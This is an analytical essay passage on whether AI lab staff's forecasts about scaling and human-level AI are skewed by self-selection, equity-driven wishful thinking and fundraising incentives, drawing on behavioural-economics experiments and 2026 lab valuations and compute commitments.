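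The first three steps are plausible and apply equally well to frontier labs. The fourth depends on a small collection of public predictions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, commissioned the collection, and AI Impacts edited it from 95 predictions down to 65, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains. Among predictions made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers.

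Grace (2015) discussed these numbers in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, before OpenAI was founded, when AGI was a fringe subject and few of the people working on it were betting on large language models. The AGI researchers of that time were more like the people who answered Altman's pitch than like the staff of a frontier lab today.

The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and AI researchers was probably not just chance. Grace reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. On a bell curve, that is a gap of about one standard deviation, roughly the smallest that a comparison of groups of 13 and 16 can reliably detect. The true gap could still be very different from 18 years. It was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty between the least optimistic.

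Some of the gap may come from how the data were gathered. The predictions were made over at least twelve years, and people tended to place human-level AI a similar number of years ahead whenever they made them. If the AGI researchers had made their predictions five years earlier on average, that alone would have made their predicted dates about five years earlier. AI Impacts hadn't checked for this. The colleague who sorted people into groups also probably knew some of their predictions already, according to Grace.

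The 18-year ceiling on selection bias is only a reasonable guess, because it depends on the fifth step. AI Impacts acknowledges that extra knowledge could have moved the AGI researchers' dates in either direction. If they had seen good evidence that others had missed, that evidence could explain the entire gap, and the selection bias would be zero. But working on a problem also teaches people how hard it is. If this moved their dates ten years later, selection could have moved them 28 years earlier and still left a gap of 18.

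Grace tried to tell the explanations apart by looking at how the predicted dates were distributed. Overoptimism about one's own project might shrink everyone's waiting time by the same fraction. Selection would leave a group that looks like the optimistic end of the wider field, and expertise might produce a narrower range of dates. All three roughly fit the data, so she concluded that the distributions couldn't show which was right. The predictions of futurists, who write about the future of technology but don't necessarily build it, are more suggestive. Their median date was around 2030, slightly earlier than the AGI researchers', so people could expect AI early without special technical knowledge. But there were only six futurists, and Grace suspected they were labelled that way partly because they were confident about future technology.

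The sixth step is right about selection itself. If 5% of an unbiased field leaves, the remaining 95% become too pessimistic by only one nineteenth as much as those who left are too optimistic. But this assumes that the field was unbiased to begin with. Altman's story of researchers who were afraid to discuss AGI suggests that it wasn't, since people avoid saying, and perhaps thinking, what could damage their careers. If mainstream researchers' dates were ten years too late for this reason, the AGI researchers' error would account for only eight years of the 18-year gap. Forecasts by people outside the labs have since moved earlier, as one would expect if the mainstream had been too pessimistic, but nobody yet knows which group's date was closer.

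A second kind of selection determines whose predictions the public hears, because people with a surprising view are more likely to announce it. AI Impacts compared predictions that people had volunteered with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates, often by around a decade, and the others gave roughly the same dates. Outsiders who listen to lab employees at conferences and on podcasts therefore hear the most outspoken members of a group that may already be more optimistic than the field as a whole.

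### Whether the early believers were selected for being right

One objection is that the labs may have gathered people with good judgement, in which case discounting their forecasts would count that judgement against them. In 2017, few people thought that more compute would be enough to produce systems as capable as today's, and those who did were largely right. The loss kept falling, and the systems became useful to hundreds of millions of people.

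Selection can bring in both real knowledge and excessive optimism, as it does among stock analysts. In *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, McNichols and O'Brien (1997) studied which companies analysts choose to follow. Their sample included 523 analysts and 3,774 companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997). Analysts tended to start covering a company when they had favourable information about it and to drop it when the information turned unfavourable. They rarely published forecasts for the companies they viewed most negatively, so the forecasts that investors saw were too optimistic as a group.

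The analysts' preferences were nevertheless informative. Companies they had just added earned a higher return on shareholders' money than those they already covered. Companies they dropped earned less, and those that none of them covered earned least of all. An investor who ignored the analysts would have lost useful information, while one who took the average published forecast at face value would have expected too much. (Analysts also want to stay on good terms with the companies they cover, so selection doesn't explain all of their optimism.)

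Early believers in scaling may be in the same position. But McNichols and O'Brien could compare thousands of companies, while the believers all made much the same bet, so their success is less informative than the analysts'.

Suppose a listener in 2017 thought it equally likely that the believers in scaling had real insight and that they were merely enthusiasts. She might have given scaling an 80% chance of working if they had insight and 40% if they didn't. After scaling worked, she should raise her probability that they had insight from 50% to 67%, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that they were lucky. The number of believers doesn't change this, since they all share the same result.

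People also tend to hear only from the believers whose bets succeeded. Van den Steen shows that when there are many firms, the best performers will nearly always have leaders with unusually strong beliefs, and so will the worst. In a simplified version of his model, a firm keeps everything its projects earn. Each project costs a random amount between 0 and 1, and pays 1 if the firm's approach is right and nothing if it is wrong. The true chance that the approach is right is 60%. A well-calibrated manager funds any project that costs less than 0.60, while an overconfident manager who is 95% sure funds any that costs less than 0.95.

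| Manager | Average result per project if the approach is right | If it is wrong | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated (60% sure) | +0.42 | −0.18 | +0.18 |
| Overconfident (95% sure) | +0.50 | −0.45 | +0.12 |

The overconfident manager makes worse decisions on average, but among firms whose approach turned out to be right, hers does better. The leaders of frontier labs chose an approach that worked. Researchers who were equally certain about robotics or hand-built reasoning in 2017 don't run companies of that size, and interviewers rarely ask them how sure they were. So the labs' success alone doesn't show that their leaders' confidence was well judged.

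Amodei's own recollection is more reassuring. If he really gave his hypothesis only a 50% chance in 2019, he bet on scaling because he rated its chances higher than other people did, not because he was certain, which is how someone with good judgement would behave.

The early believers' record is on falling error and growing abilities, and it is much weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive or what the spending will return. It also doesn't extend to everyone who works at the labs now. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2016 was backing an idea that could have damaged her career, while one who joined in 2025 already knew that scaling had worked for years and may have come for the best pay and the most compute. The later researcher needed no unusual foresight to believe in scaling, so her belief reveals little about her judgement.

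## Motivated belief: what owning equity does to judgement

A researcher who joined a frontier lab in 2025 probably received shares along with her salary. Whatever she thought about scaling before she signed, she now has a financial reason to hope it continues. If that hope gradually changes what she sincerely expects, the result is motivated belief.

### How a sincere person drifts

Suppose a lab completes 100 training runs, half of them encouraging for scaling and half disappointing, and 30% of each kind contain a bug that makes the result worthless. A researcher who checks every run throws out 15 encouraging results and 15 disappointing ones, which leaves an even split. A researcher who checks only the disappointing runs throws out 15 and keeps all 50 encouraging ones, so 59% of her remaining 85 results are encouraging. Every run she discarded contained a bug, so she can defend each decision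 to discard, and she believes what she reports.

A liar in her position would know that the split was even. An honest error could leave her just as wrong, but she would make the same error if she stood to gain from scaling's failure. The way to detect motivated belief is therefore to show people the same evidence, assign them opposite interests at random, and see whether their beliefs diverge. Random assignment also rules out self-selection, because participants don't choose their side.

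### What lab staff have at stake

OpenAI and Anthropic pay their staff partly in equity, or ownership of the company, which normally vests in instalments over several years. The more the value of an employee's equity depends on scaling, the more it could bias her judgement, and her total pay is a poor measure of that dependence. If her shares would be worth $4 million should scaling continue and $500,000 should it stall (both invented figures), her stake in scaling is $3.5 million. If the company had paid her in cash instead, she would keep the money either way. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which also earns a great deal from advertising, so Alphabet shares of the same value would give her a smaller stake in scaling.

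An employee's vested shares expose her to changes in the company's value as much as unvested ones do, until she sells them. Her skills and reputation would also lose value if the field moved to a different approach, and so would those of an academic who trains language models but owns no shares.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth. The pledge limits how much scaling can enrich them personally, but it may reduce bias in their judgement less than expected. Someone who plans to give her shares to charity still wants them to be valuable. Extra money may even matter more to her, because each additional malaria net it buys protects a child about as well as the first, whereas a billionaire gains little from another house. The founders' reputations also depend on whether they were right about scaling.

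Someone who expects human-level AI to be dangerous has a reason to hope it is far away. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues ran four experiments in which 1,116 people had to identify patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were less likely to identify the threatening patterns correctly. A lab employee who fears what she is building might likewise be slow to notice signs that it is dangerous or close. Motivated belief should therefore inflate forecasts of commercial success most clearly, while its effect on forecasts of human-level AI depends on whether the forecaster is looking forward to it.

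### Farmers and bakers

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) gave 145 Oxford students a purely financial stake in the price of wheat. Each student saw 12 charts of past prices, adapted from real stock prices, and predicted the final price for each, which would fall between £4,000 and £16,000. "Farmers" earned £1 for every £1,000 by which the final price exceeded £4,000. "Bakers", who had to buy the wheat, earned £1 for every £1,000 by which it fell short of £16,000. Mayraz halved these payments in two of the twelve sessions. Everyone could also earn a bonus for an accurate prediction, and each student was paid for one chart chosen at random. The predictions had no effect on the price.

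Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly £210 to £690. Mayraz's regression results imply that this gap is about 0.27 standard deviations of the predictions for a given chart. The relevant figure for insiders is smaller, because their forecasts should be compared with those of people who have no stake, rather than the opposite stake. If farmers and bakers were equally biased, each group's predictions were about 0.13 standard deviations from a neutral forecast.

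Some students may have hedged. A farmer could partly insure herself by predicting a low price, because she would then collect the bonus when her wheat earned her little. Hedging would shrink the gap, so the true difference in beliefs may be larger. The main estimate leaves out 13 students who admitted to shading their predictions, and including them lowers the estimate to £390.

Mayraz also tested whether paying more for accuracy would reduce the bias. In one theory, people weigh the pleasure of a hopeful belief against the harm from the mistakes it causes. If so, a bonus five times as large should cut the gap to a fifth. The last column shows the gaps this theory predicts for the two larger bonuses, calculated from the gap Mayraz observed with the smallest.

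| Largest accuracy bonus | Observed gap between farmers and bakers | Gap the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | £298 | £298 |
| £2 | £569 | £149 |
| £5 | £645 | £60 |

The gap grew, although the increase could easily be due to chance. A decline as steep as the theory predicts is unlikely on these data (p = 0.014). Mayraz prefers a model in which wishful thinking is a flaw in how people form beliefs, and they don't adjust it according to its cost. When a person's uncertainty follows a bell curve, this model gives

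shift = ψ × κ × σ²

The shift is how far her forecast moves in the direction she would like. κ is her stake, or how much she gains for each unit the price rises. σ² is the variance of the belief she would hold with no stake, so it measures her uncertainty. ψ is how prone she is to optimism. The reward for accuracy doesn't appear in the formula.

The gap in the experiment was larger when uncertainty was greater, at £635 on the charts that students found hardest to predict and £269 on the others. For a yes-or-no question, the same model multiplies the odds of the welcome answer by a fixed factor. If that factor is 1.5 (an invented figure), an estimate of 50% rises to 60%, while an estimate of 99% rises only to 99.3%.

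The same shares should therefore distort some claims about scaling much more than others. Whether the loss will fall on the next training run is fairly certain, which leaves little room for hope to bias the prediction. The return on the spending is much less certain, and it matters most to the value of the shares.

Mayraz found a gap of £628 among the more confident students and £276 among the rest, though this difference was only marginally significant. The result counts against the objection that the students thought the charts were unpredictable and simply named a price they would enjoy, because the least confident students would then have been the most biased.

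Engelmann and colleagues found that higher pay for accuracy reduced wishful thinking, but only on tasks where more mental effort makes people more accurate. That may explain Mayraz's result, since studying a chart of past prices more closely doesn't help much. Lab staff face both kinds of task. More effort helps a researcher find out whether a training run contained a bug, so a lab that rewards careful work should get more honest answers about its runs, but effort does much less to settle when human-level AI will arrive.

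### People who argue for a side

Lab researchers also explain and defend their work to recruits, customers and each other, and arguing for a position can change what a person believes about it. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions that assign sides at random. The debaters learned their motion and side, then had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they estimated the chance that a relevant factual claim was true and the chance that their side would win most of the debates in the other rooms. Their own room was left out so that confidence in their own skill didn't affect the second estimate.

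Debaters on the two sides held the same beliefs about the facts at the start of the tournament. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7.2 percentage points apart on the facts and 5.9 points apart on which side would win in other debates. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the gap between farmers and bakers, although no debater owned anything that depended on the answer. However, the debaters barely favoured their own side when asked to divide money between charities.

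After an hour of listening to their opponents, the debaters could list more opposing arguments, but the gaps between the two sides hardly changed. Most of the difference in factual beliefs remained the next day.

Debaters with more than the median experience were about 4 points apart on factual claims, while the others were 10 points apart. Experience made no difference to the gap on which side would win elsewhere. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 didn't reduce the gap on the facts. It may have cut the gap on which side would win from 9 points to 5, but that could be chance.

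The judges at these competitions, usually experienced debaters themselves, correctly predicted that debaters would persuade themselves, but overestimated how much their factual beliefs would shift. The debating community evidently knows about the bias and still has it. Similarly, a lab employee who acknowledges her conflict of interest is being open about it, but her awareness may not make her forecast more accurate.

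Believing a claim can also help a person argue for it. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher scores, so a researcher who believes in scaling may be better at recruiting people to work on it. Her job may then reward her for a belief that makes her forecasts worse.

The bias seems to arise while people read the evidence. In an experiment by Babcock and others (1995), reviewed by Schwardmann and colleagues, pairs of people took opposite sides in a fictional trial and predicted what the judge would award. Pairs disagreed more if they learned their sides before reading the case rather than after. The effect was about one standard deviation, and an exact replication found an effect about half as large. If lab staff are similar, a researcher who receives shares will read later results less neutrally than she read the papers that first convinced her of scaling.

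### When the evidence leaves little room

Wanting something to be true doesn't always distort people's beliefs, even when money is at stake. *Belief updating* (Barron, 2021) reports an experiment with 222 people in London and Berlin. A computer chose one of two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with three blue and five red. Participants knew the probability that it had chosen the mostly blue urn. They then saw five balls drawn from the chosen urn, one at a time with replacement, and gave a new estimate of the probability after each draw.

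For two of the three groups, the mostly blue urn was worth £10 and the other only £0.10, so a blue ball was good news. Someone who starts at 50% should move up to 62.5% after a blue ball and down to 37.5% after a red one. A wishful thinker would move further after blue than after red. Participants instead came close to the correct probabilities on average, whether or not they had a stake. Barron also made 45 comparisons between people who had equivalent information but different stakes or ball colours. None showed a statistically significant difference, although about two would be expected to by chance.

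In Barron's review of the economics literature, three papers reported a stronger reaction to good news, three to bad news, and five, including his own, found no difference. *Good News and Bad News are Still News* (Coutts, 2017) was one of the three that found a stronger reaction to bad news. According to Barron, Coutts also raised the stakes to as much as $80, which made no difference. Psychologists more often report a bias towards good news, but some of them dispute the methods behind that result.

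The experiments by Mayraz and Barron are compatible. Barron told his participants the starting probability and exactly how informative each ball was, so they had nothing to interpret, whereas Mayraz's participants had to interpret a price chart themselves. The results of Mayraz and of Engelmann and colleagues support the idea that ambiguity determines when wishful thinking appears. But Barron points out that ambiguity doesn't explain the pattern across the literature, because studies in which people had to form their own starting beliefs also have conflicting results.

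A frontier lab produces both clear and ambiguous evidence about scaling. A team that predicted a loss of 2.10 and got 2.15 (invented figures) has little room for interpretation. The team's model may also fail at a long software project, and nobody can say exactly how much more likely that failure would be if scaling were running out. An employee could judge the loss correctly and still interpret the failed project too hopefully.

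### Optimism in Google's prediction markets

Some evidence comes from Google employees, many of whom presumably owned the company's shares. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied markets in which they bet on the company's quarterly goals. For example, a contract might pay out if a product launched on time. If it traded at 60% of its potential payout, that implied roughly a 60% chance of an on-time launch. Employees bet play money, which Google converted into raffle tickets for about $10,000 in prizes each quarter.

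In Google's internal prediction markets, contracts on good outcomes for the company were overpriced. The bias came mainly from markets on whether projects would finish on schedule, an outcome the staff could influence. Markets on product quality and on demand for Google's products showed no statistically significant optimism. Employees working on a project, and their friends, were more likely to bet optimistically on it. They may have believed in the project or wanted management to think it was going well.

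When Google's share price rose by 2% in a day, contracts on good outcomes cost 3 to 4 percentage points more than usual. The effect was gone within two days, while the employees still had whatever wealth they had gained, which suggests that owning shares wasn't the cause. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that the share price was changing the mood of the whole company. Their result shows that good financial news can briefly make staff more optimistic about unrelated deadlines, but it doesn't measure the lasting effect of holding equity.

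Newly hired staff made more optimistic bets than long-serving employees, who had had more time to accumulate shares. One might expect the reverse if equity steadily increased optimism. Most of the new hires had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they hadn't yet learned how often projects run late. Google advised its teams to set goals that they would meet about 65% of the time, so a newcomer who mistook a goal for a forecast would be too optimistic. Long-serving programmers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and earned more. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of equity, since the longer-serving staff also had more experience and Cowgill and Zitzewitz had no data on how many shares each employee owned.

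The optimism had essentially disappeared by the end of the 2005 to 2007 period. Traders learned from experience, and those who did badly tended to stop trading. Employees were also willing to bet against the company's goals. An executive joked about the "lack of brown-nosing at this company" after they correctly predicted that Google would keep failing to fill a senior position.

### Ownership and the housing boom

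Experiments can't give people millions of dollars in shares, but events outside the laboratory sometimes create larger stakes. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research by Di Tella and others (2007) on squatters, some of whom gained legal ownership of their land almost by chance. The new owners became more favourable towards free markets. This was a change in general outlook rather than in a forecast, but it resulted from ownership, and self-selection can't easily explain it.

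In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) traced the homes that mid-level managers in securitisation bought and sold before the 2008 financial crisis. These managers worked in the business of bundling mortgages and other loans into bonds, and their careers depended on a boom. Any who secretly expected house prices to collapse should have sold their own homes or avoided buying. On average, the managers did neither, and they timed the market no better than stock analysts and lawyers did.

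These managers apparently believed in the boom, which counts against strategic optimism as the main explanation for what the industry told its customers. Their pay may not have caused the belief, because people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to choose the job. Still, the case shows that specialists with plenty of data and a lot of their own money at risk can share a serious mistake.

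### How denial spreads through a company

Beliefs also move between colleagues. In an earlier paper on the Google markets, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that employees who sat within a few feet of one another made strongly correlated trades. Neighbours may simply have shared useful information. But the economist Roland Bénabou, in *Groupthink* (2013), shows how wishful thinking could spread in the same way, even if nobody persuades anybody. His model works roughly as follows:

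1. A group is working on a joint project when bad news about it arrives.
2. Each member either accepts the news or puts it out of her mind. A member who accepts it stops investing in the project, while one in denial carries on.
3. Until the project ends, each member's mood depends on how she expects it to turn out. Denial lets her stay hopeful, but she wastes whatever she continues to invest.
4. The project ends, and the result for each member depends on what all of them did.

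The result a realist must face therefore depends on her colleagues. Suppose a group has ten members. A member in denial expects a result worth 10 points to her, while a realist expects the true result. Each point a member expects adds half a point to her mood while she waits. Denial also wastes effort worth 4 points to her, so she gains from it only if it improves her mood by more than 4 points.

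If the bad news is true, her colleagues' denial could make the result worse, perhaps because they keep spending the company's money. For example, the true result might be worth 5 points if all nine colleagues are realists, and one point less for each one in denial. Or their denial could help, because they keep working and rescue part of the project. The true result might then be worth nothing if all nine are realists, and one point more for each one in denial.

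| Colleagues in denial | True result if denial does harm | Mood gained by denial | True result if denial helps | Mood gained by denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.0 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 9 | −4 | 7.0 | 9 | 0.5 |

When denial does harm, it spreads. If none of her colleagues are in denial, a member would gain only 2.5 points in mood from denial, less than the 4 she would lose. If nine are, the truth is so unpleasant that she would gain 7. The group can therefore settle into complete realism or complete denial, and once more than three members are in denial, the rest join them. When denial helps, members have less to dread as more of their colleagues carry on, so only two or three end up in denial.

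Bénabou's full model also allows for members who know they tend to forget bad news and so partly distrust their own optimism. The choice in the second step doesn't have to be conscious and can be as small as not opening a report.

If a team at a lab persists with a struggling training run and finds a way to fix it, everyone who owns shares benefits. But a lab that keeps buying compute after the returns have disappeared could go bankrupt, as Amodei has warned. An employee who can't sell her shares would find it painful to admit that her colleagues are destroying their value, so she has a strong motive to ignore the evidence. Denial is most likely to spread this way when the people in denial control the budget, because their decisions affect everybody's shares. It should spread less among employees who can sell easily or find an equally good job elsewhere, since their colleagues' mistakes harm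 them less.

The model shows that denial could spread within an AI lab, but not that it has. It also assumes there is bad news to deny, which would not be true of a company where progress really is continuing.

### From experiments to lab staff

None of these studies tested frontier lab employees. The experiments by Mayraz and by Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that having a stake biases people's judgement by about 0.13 standard deviations relative to having none. On LEAP's question about the rapid scenario, a bias of that size would move an answer by about 2 percentage points, for example from 20% to 22%.

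A student in Mayraz's experiment could make at most £12 from the price of wheat, while the hypothetical lab employee's shares give her a stake about 200,000 times as large. In Mayraz's formula, bias grows in proportion to the stake. The formula can't hold for money over such a range, because it would put her forecast an absurd 26,000 or so standard deviations from a neutral one. The model is about how much a person cares about the outcome, and her second million matters less to her than her first. It is still reasonable to expect a larger bias than in the experiments, but we can't tell from them how much larger.

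The rough ceiling from LEAP on the extra optimism of employees at the leading companies is about 0.6 standard deviations, and it includes every cause. A motivated bias between four and five times the size of the experimental one would account for all of it, leaving nothing for self-selection to explain. Founders and chief executives could be more biased than that, because they usually own much more equity and have spent years arguing for scaling in public.

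Lab staff get frequent feedback, which should help them judge questions that are settled quickly. Google's employees lost their optimism about deadlines over a couple of years of quarterly results, and a researcher who regularly predicts the outcome of training runs gets similar feedback. But longer-range forecasts are more uncertain, which leaves more room for wishful thinking. No quarterly result settles whether human-level AI will arrive by 2035, and encouraging results along the way can be compatible with either answer.

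Expert colleagues probably correct each other's mistakes on specific technical questions. Similarly, the debaters' experience reduced their bias on individual facts, but not their bias about which side had the stronger case, which is closer to what a lab employee judges when she says that scaling will continue.

A lab employee's colleagues want the same outcome she does. Mayraz could cancel out much of the bias by averaging the predictions of farmers and bakers, who had opposite stakes, but at a lab nearly everyone who owns shares gains if scaling continues. In Google's prediction markets, sceptics could profit from their colleagues' optimism, and their trades helped correct prices. A lab employee who thinks her colleagues are too hopeful about 2035 usually has no such market.

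A direct test would compare employees' forecasts before and after their shares jumped in value. News about the technology often causes those jumps, so the test would also need people who saw the same news but owned no shares. Some labs hire contractors who work beside the permanent staff and receive no equity. If both groups answered the same questions each quarter, and the gap between their forecasts widened whenever the share price rose, equity would be the most likely cause.

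## Strategic optimism: what fundraising and compute commitments reward

Strategic optimists sound more confident than they are, unlike lab employees whose shares have biased their judgement but who still say what they think. A strategic optimist can do this without saying anything false. For example, an executive who is disappointed with his lab's newest model can truthfully tell investors that its models' loss is still falling, and let them assume that the new model is good.

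### What confidence buys

In *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), an early version of the funding argument, Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, argued that organisations attract money by predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon, so outsiders should be suspicious of such predictions. Her example was an organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, so nobody could check them. She described this incentive when far less money was involved, and she didn't measure its effect.

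A lab's valuation depends on a future that nobody can observe yet. Suppose investors think a lab will be worth $2 trillion if scaling pays off and $200 billion if it doesn't (both figures are invented). They should value it at $1.46 trillion if they are 70% confident that scaling will pay off, and at $1.28 trillion if they are 60% confident. Those ten percentage points of confidence are worth $180 billion to the lab's owners, more than five times the $33.2 billion of revenue that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

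Investors know that executives exaggerate, but executives still have an incentive to do it, so exaggeration can persist even when it fools nobody. If investors subtract ten points from whatever confidence a chief executive states, one who is 60% confident and says so will seem only 50% confident. She has to say 70% to be understood correctly.

Confidence also helps with people who aren't buying shares. Recruits who expect scaling to continue will value the equity in a job offer more highly. A cloud company that builds data centres for a lab spends much of the money before the lab pays, so it is in effect extending credit. Governments base policy on what they expect from AI. Time reported in November 2024 that American restrictions on chip exports, and a rule requiring developers to share information about very large models, both assumed that models would keep getting bigger. A lab that wants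 permits or power lines has a better case if officials expect that growth.

### The latest valuations

OpenAI and Anthropic both raised money repeatedly in 2026. The table lists the main events.

| 2026 | Company | Money raised or sought | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI | Raised $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May | Anthropic | Raised $65 billion | $965 billion |
| September | OpenAI | Sought $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion |
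| November | Anthropic | Raised $107 billion by going public and through a private sale of shares | About $1.5 trillion |
| By 1 December | OpenAI | Sought up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |

Anthropic's figure for May comes from Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Its initial public offering (IPO) followed on 19 November. News reports disagree about the company's value, mostly because they use different share prices. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and trading opened at $111.50, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The offering price implies a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and the opening price implies about $2 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed that day at just over $97. By the start of December the company was worth about $1.4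 trillion, which puts the shares slightly below the offering price.

OpenAI filed a confidential draft of its prospectus in June, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", as quoted in Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). The company now plans to list in the first half of 2027. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting, says OpenAI had cut both the target and the valuation for a funding round but still not completed it. According to an earlier CNBC report, relayed in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, OpenAI was raising $15 billion at the same valuation.

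So investors aren't simply accepting what the labs tell them. OpenAI's earlier rounds had usually exceeded their targets, but in this one it had to lower its price. That makes confidence more valuable to OpenAI, since it still needs the money and investors have become harder to convince.

### How compute commitments raise the price of doubt

A lab has to reserve chips and data centres years ahead. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, and must pay this however its business performs. Totals for all its compute commitments, apparently including contracts it can cancel, range from about $800 billion to nearly $900 billion.

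The $417 billion equaled nearly 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's sales rate in the first half of 2026, and a little over six years at its third-quarter rate. Growth makes the debt manageable, but the company has little protection if growth stops, because its customers pay for what they use while many of its costs are fixed. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company also needs a steady supply of better models, because models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter.

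Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX over a period ending in 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The Amazon contract averages $11 billion a year. The SpaceX contract will cost about $37 billion a year at full capacity, more than half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. But from early 2027 Anthropic can leave the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, an option it would have little use for if it had no doubts about demand.

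Even the fixed commitments are imperfect evidence of belief. Shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, so once a company is bankrupt, it makes no difference to them whether it owed $400 billion or $800 billion. Suppliers and lenders bear the remaining losses.

OpenAI's plans are larger relative to its revenue. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company projected $856 billion of compute spending through 2030. That averages $171 billion a year if it covers the five calendar years from 2026 to 2030, or $214 billion a year if it starts in 2027.

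Axios reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. Either average is at least 2.4 times that. Using this revenue figure also makes the ratio smaller, because recurring revenue of this kind scales income from a short recent period up to a full year. OpenAI's actual revenue in the third quarter was about $10 billion, or $40 billion a year at that rate.

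The two revenue figures are hard to reconcile, as OpenAI looks 75% bigger by one than by the other. The company says its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter. If that revenue reached $70 billion by the end of the quarter, it would have started at about $41 billion, and steady growth would have brought in nearly $14 billion over the quarter. Perhaps most of the growth came in the last days of September, or the larger figure counts income that OpenAI doesn't book as revenue, or the unnamed sources were wrong.

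OpenAI told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. The table assumes that both forecasts are correct and that the $856 billion covers 2026 to 2030, and it varies what happens after 2027.

| Yearly growth after 2027 | Revenue in 2030 | Total revenue, 2026–2030 | Compute spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $181 billion | $599 billion | 143% |
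| 50% | $354 billion | $888 billion | 96% |
| 100% | $840 billion | $1,610 billion | 53% |

After tripling its revenue in 2027, OpenAI would have to grow by almost 50% a year for three more years to cover its compute, with nothing left for salaries. Its revenue would have to double in each of those years to bring compute spending down to about half of revenue, roughly Anthropic's share in the second quarter of 2026.

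With 20% growth, OpenAI would be $257 billion short. If it raised that by selling new shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the buyers would own 17% of the company. If an admission that progress was slowing halved the valuation, they would own 29%. Lenders would probably ask for more too, and OpenAI doesn't yet have a credit rating from the main agencies. An executive who voices doubts may therefore make the money harder to raise, which means less compute and slower progress. He could honestly believe that scaling will work only if people keep paying for it, and that voicing doubts would make it more likely to fail.

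This calculation probably overstates the danger in one respect, because the projection doesn't bind OpenAI, which could cut its plans if revenue disappointed. Bad news can also lower a company's valuation less than executives fear. When Anthropic told shareholders in October that its quarterly growth had fallen from 145% to 45%, prediction markets lowered its expected valuation by only about 4%, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, because people already knew that it had had a difficult quarter. For a $1.5 trillion company, though, 4% is still $60 billion. And in June, even a report that OpenAI might postpone its IPO hurt several banks and SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*.

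All of this gives the labs a strong motive to exaggerate, but they may still be telling the truth. The size of the sums therefore can't show how much of their public confidence is strategic.

### Investors before and after they buy

An investor who is wrong about scaling loses money, so she has good reason to think carefully before she buys. She would also prefer other people to be doubtful then, since their doubts keep the price down. Once she owns the shares, she gains by persuading others to want them. If she later loses faith, she still gains from sounding confident until she has sold. Her purchase is therefore fairly good evidence of what she believed that day, and much better evidence than the interviews she gives afterwards.

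Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that trends in compute and algorithms made AGI by 2027 plausible, and that companies would build far more expensive computing clusters to get there. At about the same time, he was setting up an investment firm focused on AGI. His fund later invested in companies that would profit from the build-out, including chip and power suppliers.

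The timing of Aschenbrenner's trades suggests he meant what he wrote in the essay. He published it before buying, which risked making his purchases more expensive, whereas someone who only wanted to push up the price of his holdings would have bought first. But his new fund also needed clients, and a widely read essay helps to find them. Fund managers usually keep a share of any profits without having to repay losses, so a manager who is wrongly confident loses less than his clients do.

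His returns can't show whether the essay was right, either. Chip and power companies earn money when labs spend it, whether or not the labs ever earn it back. A fund invested in these suppliers could do very well even if AGI doesn't arrive by 2027 and the labs' own investors lose heavily.

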